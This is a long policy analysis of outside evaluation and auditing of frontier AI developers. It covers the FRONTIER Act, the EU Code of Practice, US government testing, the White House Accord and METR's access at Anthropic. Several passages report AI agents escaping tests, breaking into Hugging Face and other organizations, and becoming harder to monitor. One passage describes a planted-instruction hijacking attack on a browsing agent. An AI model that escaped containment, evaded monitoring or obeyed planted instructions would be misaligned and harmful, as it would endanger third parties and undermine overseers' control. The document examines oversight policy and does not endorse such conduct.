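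A policy framework that Anthropic released with the essay would require a developer to work regularly with at least one evaluator that had no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. It could publish criticism freely as long as it kept confidential information secret. Anthropic also suggests that the government explore licensing evaluators and either pay for them itself or arrange pooled funding. Anthropic thus accepts the objection about payment, but under its framework the developer would still choose the evaluator.

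OpenAI's statements about the state laws focused on leaving technical reviews to the federal government, though its support for the Illinois law suggests that it doesn't object to outside checks in principle. The evidence of support from Google DeepMind is weaker. Fathom counts it as part of the convergence, but Google wasn't named among the supporters of the Illinois law, which required less than the FRONTIER Act would.

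Not everyone in the industry supports the federal approach either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements." Supporters such as Policy Gradients reply that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government.

### What preemption would give them

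The FRONTIER Act offers developers preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, but no presumption or safe harbor. States could no longer impose new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the sponsors have in mind.

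A company that cared only about its current duties would gain little from this exchange, because it would swap three fairly similar state laws for a federal one with larger fines, a stricter assessment and emergency orders. The exchange looks better to a company that expects a dozen more states to pass their own versions, or one of them to require certification before release. The bill would also stop any other part of the federal government, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. That could be valuable to a developer that fears a sudden political decision.

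Preemption would cover less than developers might hope. State attorneys general could still receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. Victims could still sue for negligence. California's and Connecticut's voluntary schemes could probably continue too, because they don't impose obligations on developers. A state could apparently even revive SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, since the bill's wording covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports. Developers would certainly ask courts to read the bill more broadly, and a court might do so.

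Preemption also works differently from protection in court as an incentive. Under the early SB 813, a developer would have had the presumption only while it held a certificate. Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer would benefit from preemption as soon as the bill became law, even one that was failing its assessments. Preemption can persuade companies to support the bill, but after it passed, their only reasons to cooperate with the IVO would be the fines, the emergency orders and any embarrassment from a bad report.

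## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the FRONTIER Act, is already in force, and it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Act states the duties of frontier developers only briefly. A much longer Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them, and developers commented on it throughout the drafting. Under the code, outsiders must evaluate the most capable models before release, with some exceptions. These evaluations are not certification, because a developer can release a model without anyone's approval.

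### What the law requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through organized attempts to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Publishing the model's weights doesn't exempt a company from these duties.

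The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The people who drafted the code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update it.

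The duties began on August 2, 2025, with a transition period for older models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the duties until a year later. It can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the cap would be $150 million, or 50 times Illinois's maximum fine for a single violation.

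These penalties are for breaking the Act, not the code. A company can ignore the code and still obey the law, but it then has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote it in about nine months. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

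Anyone in the code's plenary, a large assembly of companies, researchers and campaign groups, could join the working groups' discussions. When the European Commission published the third draft in March 2025, it also offered dedicated workshops to developers and to representatives of national governments. It said the chairs planned to invite civil-society groups and companies that use the models to additional workshops. That spring, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the largest developers had privileged access to the drafters.

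The text did change in ways that developers would have liked. The first draft, as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office among the possible testers. The final chapter doesn't give the AI Office this role, and two exceptions let a developer do without any outside evaluator. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models and no longer included numerical performance indicators. The final chapter has 10, but that drop means little by itself, since drafters can merge commitments without weakening them.

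It's hard to tell how much of this the developers caused. The drafters said they faced difficult legal constraints, and a code meant to explain a law can't easily demand much more than the law does. The final chapter also specifies how much time and what kinds of access evaluators should get, which the quoted sentence in the first draft did not.

The drafters needed developers' knowledge of how long it takes to prepare a model for testing, and of how an outsider could examine a model's internal workings without making it easier to steal. But academic and non-profit evaluators also know what access they lack, and they have no product to protect. Developers' technical knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to give them separate meetings. Publishing what each company asked for in those meetings would have answered much of the complaint about capture.

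### What outside evaluators receive

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. A company that signs the code promises to involve outsiders both before a model goes on sale and while customers are using it.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators | The developer | The developer, using criteria it has published |
| Access | Whatever the tests need, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards | Free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards |
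| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks | No set period |
| Results | The developer sends any available report to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements | The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days |

The developer also has to provide computing power and engineering help. It can't store or study the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the same tests. After release, it promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, even if they publish embarrassing findings.

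The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how the outsiders' findings influenced its decision. The public gets at most a summary. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version first, so the AI Office might not see the detailed results until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

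An outside evaluator can't stop a release. The company promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. If an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, the company can add safeguards or argue that its existing ones are good enough. The AI Office can disagree and use its powers under the Act, though probably after the launch.

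Illinois and the EU chose nearly opposite kinds of outside check. An Illinois auditor will review whether the company followed its own framework, without necessarily examining a model, while the European evaluator tests the model but doesn't have to examine the company. The chapter mentions outside auditors as one possible source of assurance but doesn't require them. Even for security, it asks for an independent review only where the company's own expertise is inadequate. A developer that sells in both places will eventually need both kinds of check, which together come closer to what Brundage and colleagues want than either does alone.

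### Doing without an evaluator

A developer can skip the outside evaluation before release if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to show that the new model creates no materially different danger, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and has no other known feature that would make it riskier. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for hacking but not for biological weapons.

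Suppose a company releases a large model after full outside testing, then makes a smaller, cheaper one that does no better on any of the tests. Repeating the whole evaluation would waste time, so it makes sense that the exception lets the company skip it. If the company instead releases a new flagship that is much better at hacking, it can't use the exception for the hacking risk.

The exemption has two weak points. The reference model can be one that went on sale before the chapter's publication in July 2025, even if no outsider ever evaluated it, provided there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers may also disregard a minor improvement in capabilities that doesn't materially increase the risk. A company could try to combine these provisions by releasing a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and using each as the reference for the next. The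 chapter doesn't expressly forbid this, but the company must justify each exemption to the AI Office, which could examine the earlier models in the series.

The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Without such an exception, a shortage of biosecurity specialists could keep a model off the market for months. But the exception gives a developer that doesn't want an evaluator little reason to make the job attractive. A call of 20 business days followed by 20 days of testing also adds about eight weeks if neither overlaps with other work, so a developer that starts late will be under pressure to conclude that nobody is suitable.

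In either case, the company has to explain in its report to the AI Office why it used the exception. This makes the exceptions less generous than they first look, provided the office's staff have time to read the explanations.

### Who should pay

The chapter sets three qualifications for pre-release evaluators: expertise, information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. None of these is about money, and the developer chooses the evaluator, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office, which is a small improvement on the Illinois law.

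*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each AI company would contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors so that none became too close to a company. The plan's model is a German inspection association that more than 20 business owners founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into TÜV, which now inspects products ranging from cars to medical devices.

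Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest level described by Brundage and colleagues, which is enough for serious work. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on companies to join. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the first members and provide the first money, and a developer that disliked its assessor could stop contributing. The EU could prevent this by requiring every company with a systemic-risk model to contribute, which would make the payments similar to INPO's dues, with a regulator to enforce them.

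### Who signed, and what they gained

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces a company's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. A signatory that breaks the Act can still be fined. The main benefit is knowing roughly what the AI Office will ask for. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently, according to Commission text quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. OpenAI also tried to use its signature outside the EU by asking California to accept the code in place of the state's own rules.

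The Commission's list has 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are small companies that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. Anthropic said the code supported transparency and accountability, which the company had long favored. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to offer its models in Europe. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, which suggests it saw signing as the better of two unwelcome choices.

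xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation. It must therefore show by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first objection is odd because the code's main attraction is greater certainty, though a long list of specific promises does create more ways to break one. The second objection is partly right. The Act requires evaluations, but its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", so a company that has not signed could argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough.

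Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disagrees. She told reporters in November 2026 that the Act requires developers to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she's right, Meta gained little by refusing. If Meta's reading is right, it avoided the part of the code that matters most here, and signatories accepted outside evaluation that the law did not require.

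### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office can itself evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

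These requests coincided with growing alarm about AI agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

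The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents after deciding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On November 6 it sent both companies more questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

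Virkkunen said that every company had answered the August requests. She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so the five days don't start if a company fails to notice its model's involvement because it monitors its agents badly.

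Some news reports called these requests an investigation, but in November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation of a model or a recall. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission may still be building the capacity it needs. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was setting up its own secure facilities for testing advanced models. The code's drafters had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and had urged it to recruit more like the UK AI Security Institute, which pays well and approaches candidates directly.

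In November, several European non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to go further. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, and to verify what developers tell it, such as how much computing power they use. This criticism of the code is fair, since the AI Office otherwise relies on the developer's account of nearly everything except the outside evaluation. Hungary has separately proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

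No public evidence yet shows that the AI Office treats signatories better than other companies. It has not named the companies that received the first requests, and the two it has questioned most publicly, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the code. It has distinguished most clearly between companies that were already talking to it and companies that were not.

### A model that escapes from a test

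The incidents also exposed a legal problem. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, so it would not cover a model that escapes during testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the AI Office could act after an escape but could not inspect the laboratory's precautions beforehand, when an inspection would be most useful.

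Signing may make a difference because the Safety and Security chapter commits companies to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Having signed, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to claim that their tests are outside the AI Office's authority. A court might still decide that a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's powers beyond the Act, and a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to argue this.

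### How much the European market secured

OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting outsiders test their models before the code existed, so that testing owes little to the European market. The market's clearest effect is on what developers disclose. The AI Office found voluntary disclosure inadequate and asked for more, and every developer it had written to in August replied. Under a purely voluntary code, the office would have had no way to punish a false answer.

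Meta's conduct is the best evidence that a voluntary code with no law behind it would have achieved less. In 2024 Meta joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul, which included support for outside testing. No regulator could enforce those promises. A year later Meta refused to sign the EU code, which is connected to a law with fines. It can't have objected only to the copyright rules, because it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. The Act still requires Meta to assess risks from its most capable models, report incidents and answer questions, though perhaps not to hire an outside evaluator. Without the Act, Meta would have had no European duties for those models after refusing.

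The European market is a strong inducement because the rule also binds rivals. In the two-developer game, this removes most of the advantage of releasing without the required checks, at least in Europe. But a developer can sell elsewhere first. Suppose the checks would delay a model by two months and the company expects to earn $6 billion from it over a year, a sixth of that in Europe. Delaying the release everywhere would cost about $1 billion. Delaying it only in Europe while doing the checks would cost about $170 million. Europeans would get the model late, but they would be exposed to any danger that crosses borders as soon as the model was released elsewhere.

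In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in Europe because the regulatory environment was unpredictable, although it told Axios that its concern was data-protection law, not the AI Act. The Commission has declined to discuss which versions of advanced models are available in the EU, so it's difficult to know whether the Act has caused similar delays.

Access to the EU market probably secured cooperation that a voluntary code would not have, mainly in the form of reports and answers to questions. It hasn't led companies to seek approval before release, because the EU didn't ask them to. It is less certain whether market access can bring about outside evaluation at companies that would rather avoid it. If the AI Office required Meta to bring in independent evaluators and Meta complied, that would be far better evidence of the market's power than the signatures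 of companies that were already using such evaluators.

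## Government testing agreements and the White House Accord

The British and American governments each have an institute that evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements, so they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A presidential order of June 2026 added a more secretive evaluation for models that are good at hacking, and in September six companies signed a White House accord promising outside audits. None of this is certification, because a developer can release its model whatever the evaluators or auditors find.

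### How the institutes get models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, also relies on developers' consent.

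OpenAI described its work with both institutes in September 2025. It gave the British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what the models should refuse. With this kind of access, a tester can tell whether a dangerous request failed because the model lacked the knowledge or because a filter blocked it. The testers privately reported more than a dozen problems to OpenAI, which changed its filters and policies in response. The institutes publish some results, but the company decides when a model is ready for release.

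CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user, and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which planted instructions trick the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

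This is OpenAI's own account, and companies choose which stories to tell. But it isn't especially flattering, since the flaws were in a product already in use and government testers found something the company's own staff had missed. The repair took a day, though, so OpenAI never had to choose between safety and a launch date.

### Who gets access, and for how long

Governments without such a relationship can wait longer. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, because the model could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The European Commission wanted access. PPC Land reported that people familiar with the talks told CNBC that Anthropic said it needed the American government's permission, and that Washington opposed sharing the model widely with other governments. The Commission confirmed an agreement on June 1, after several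 meetings, though the terms were still unclear. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

Private evaluators often have too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit, but then got only four days. A standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another non-profit, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

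A government institute has more to offer a developer than SecureBio does, so it can probably negotiate better terms. But it still has to negotiate, and a developer in a hurry can offer it less time to test the next model.

### From 90 days to 30

Mythos alarmed officials in Washington, and the administration began drafting an order on advanced models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony because he feared the text would endanger America's lead over China. The draft, which Politico published the next day, gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, attributes the delay to industry objections, including those of David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI.

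Trump signed the order without a ceremony on June 2, with the window shortened to 30 days. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) confirms the change. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the shelved and signed versions nearly identical, so the shorter window may be most of what the industry won.

The shorter review was worth winning because delays are expensive. The developer from the previous section expects to earn $6 billion from a model over a year. If the review holds up a model that is otherwise ready, a 90-day delay would cost the company about $1.5 billion and a 30-day delay about $500 million. Both costs would be lower in practice, because the company could do some of its own testing during the review.

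The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Most descriptions of the order differ from its text. For example, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a review before public release. Under the order's text, if a model went to banks and technology companies first, as Mythos did, the government would see it before they did. The government would also help choose the trusted partners, which gives it some influence over a developer's first customers.

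Thirty days is also the maximum for an American review, while the European code sets a minimum of 20 business days for most risks. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the longest American review would be about as long as the shortest one normally allowed under the European code.

Some commentators saw the order as a return to the policy of President Biden, whose order had required developers to share their safety test results. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Trump's order is voluntary, but companies that take part let the government use the model itself, which is better evidence than the test results Biden required.

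The order also states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or approval before release. EY thinks mandatory approval would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for companies that sell to it.

### A threshold that companies may not be able to see

The order applies only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spy agency, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

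Even for hacking, it is hard to define which models need review. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land summarizes, points out that a model may look harmless when tested alone but become a powerful weapon when connected to other software. He wants the definition to cover whole systems. Dangerous products will escape review if the definition is too narrow, but the government will run out of qualified testers if it is too broad.

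Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed them, and that the White House would not say whether it would publish them. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), lists the same four companies and gives the dates of the briefings as August 3 and 4.

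The unpublished framework puts developers who were not briefed on it at a disadvantage. Suppose a smaller company trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the order, it can ask officials whether the model qualifies, but it would have to ask, and perhaps reveal what the model can do, before knowing how the reviews work or how officials would protect its secrets. A company that had attended a briefing could first decide with its lawyers whether to ask.

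Secrecy also makes the framework a poor basis for conditional commitments between rivals, because each company needs to verify that the other is complying. If the threshold is classified and the reviews are confidential, neither company can tell whether the other submitted its model, or whether the model was covered. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a company could train a model to do badly on them. The rules on timing, confidentiality and who may take part are less sensitive, and the government could publish them separately.

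Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had a different worry. He told O'Brien that the order gave the NSA's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against a company it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic. This worry had some basis, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge blocked the label in March.

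### What the Accord contains

By September, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems, and public concern was growing before the November elections. On September 29, Trump met technology executives for lunch and posted a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

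The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's wording. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards.

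The outside check is closer to an audit than to an evaluation, because the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with a filter that it intended to stop only the most obvious requests for help with a pathogen. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported a similar criticism from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who said that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

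The table compares the Accord with the two kinds of government testing.

| | Institutes' agreements | June 2026 order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of check | Evaluation of models and safeguards | Evaluation of hacking ability | Audit of internal controls |
| What the developer gives | Early access to models, sometimes without safeguards | Access for up to 30 days before other partners | Whatever it agrees with its auditor |
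| Who does the checking | Government staff | The NSA with other agencies | An auditor the company hires |
| Who learns the result | The developer, and the public in some cases | The government, and the developer "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |
| Legal penalty for refusing | None | None | None |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds that it has no legal obligation, penalty, agency to supervise compliance or government certificate. The text does suggest that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

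The Accord was nevertheless a change of policy. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the groups best qualified to assess frontier models. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters, she writes, generally favor slowing AI down. Trump had also called fears of AI doom a hoax, so his endorsement of outside audits makes it harder for a developer to dismiss them as partisan.

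### Two months later

The Accord contained no dates. On December 3, administration officials met representatives of all six companies and announced a timeline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. Each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it would put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

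The dates make the promise much easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The dates will probably be easiest to meet for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already expanding their work with outside evaluators before they signed.

Google and xAI had let CAISI examine their models before release. SpaceX now runs Musk's AI business and represented it at the December meeting. An auditor would add a check on whether a company notices when a model misbehaves inside the company's own systems. Nvidia is an odd signatory because it is mainly a chip company, and the Accord is written for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Its auditor may have less to examine than the other companies' auditors.

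Meta's signature is the most revealing because the company had already accepted the unenforceable Seoul commitments and refused to sign the European code. The Accord is another set of promises without penalties. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", and he may well mean it, but Meta's record so far fits a company that accepts outside checks when it can stop them at any time. Hiring a demanding auditor and publishing the auditor's findings would change that record.

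The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will audit, so a company might ask its new auditor to help write those standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about firms checking controls they helped design. She also points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. She is right about this gap, though her firm sells such audits and would benefit from a rule that favored accredited firms.

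The Accord also does little to reassure one company about another. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind everyone at once and under which a slowdown could be verified. Under the Accord, Google's auditor reports to Google's board, and OpenAI learns the findings only if Google publishes the report.

### What government can offer without a veto

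Intelligence agencies know things about hacking that developers don't, such as how foreign spies break into networks and which important systems have weak defenses, so they can test a model against more realistic targets. Developers would probably like this knowledge, but the order promises them the test results only "as appropriate". A company that learns its model failed a classified test may not learn enough to fix it.

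Government testing also gives a company credibility. PPC Land expects business customers and investors to notice which developers take part, and McDonogh thinks voluntary reviews tend to become expected and eventually mandatory. But the more a test relies on secrets, the less outsiders can say about what passing it means. Customers who can't see the result have to trust that the company would have delayed the launch if the result had been bad.

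The government's goodwill also matters to developers. The Pentagon is a large customer and a dangerous opponent, and Anthropic had reason to welcome a chance to work with the administration in June. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks American laboratories will take part if only to head off stricter regulation. PPC Land reports both views, along with McDonogh's objection that companies that already test carefully will volunteer, while careless ones will decline without consequences.

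These benefits are enough to explain why so many developers cooperate, because cooperation is a small burden. They can stop whenever they like, and most repairs are probably quick. A serious flaw that takes a long time to fix would test whether developers keep cooperating with a voluntary scheme.

Suppose government testers find such a flaw in the $6 billion model, and fixing it would take two months and cost about $1 billion in delayed revenue. If the company launches anyway, there is a 2 percent chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the company ought to wait. But its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it will launch if it considers only its own money. Better classified knowledge doesn't change this, and a good relationship with the testers changes it only if launching would cost the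 company more than $900 million in lost goodwill. An authority with the power to refuse the release could stop the launch without the company's agreement.

Washington does have some informal power. Anthropic apparently thought it needed permission to share Mythos with the European Commission, and a company that depends on federal contracts will hesitate to ignore a warning from the NSA. But informal power is unpredictable, and officials may use it for reasons unrelated to safety, as the judge found the Pentagon had done when it retaliated against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with a procedure for emergency orders.

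### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 30, the day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can compel a company to hand over documents, so the laboratories could not treat its questions as voluntary.

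The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims might give the Accord some of the legal force its text lacks. The FTC has long treated a company's breach of its published privacy policy as deception. It could argue the same about a developer that told customers an independent auditor was checking its controls when the auditor had seen almost nothing. A general pledge at the White House would be a weaker basis for a case than a specific claim on a product page, so lawyers may advise companies to say as little as possible about their audits.

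The FTC can't approve or reject a model, and its cases usually come after the harm. They also take years, by which time a developer will have replaced the model several times. The FTC's main advantage over CAISI is that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the questions. But the president appoints the FTC's leaders, and Trump has rejected regulating AI in advance, so a developer on good terms with the White House may not expect an FTC inquiry to go far.

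## METR's access inside Anthropic

Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, now have office space inside Anthropic, which announced the arrangement on October 15, 2026. Three weeks later, METR published the results of a separate project, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because Anthropic's own AI was helping. Both projects are closest to audits, because METR uses non-public information to check Anthropic's claims about its risks. Neither is certification, because Anthropic can train and release models without METR's approval. Unlike the FTC, METR also can't compel Anthropic to hand over documents.

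### What the six evaluators can see

The six have company hardware and can use internal systems to roughly the same extent as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This employee-like access covers internal tools, data and staff. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch story. That could help METR learn about internal tools that an auditor wouldn't know to ask for.

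Anthropic made exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters describes these as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists them as things Anthropic can remove from METR's publications, and both accounts could be true.

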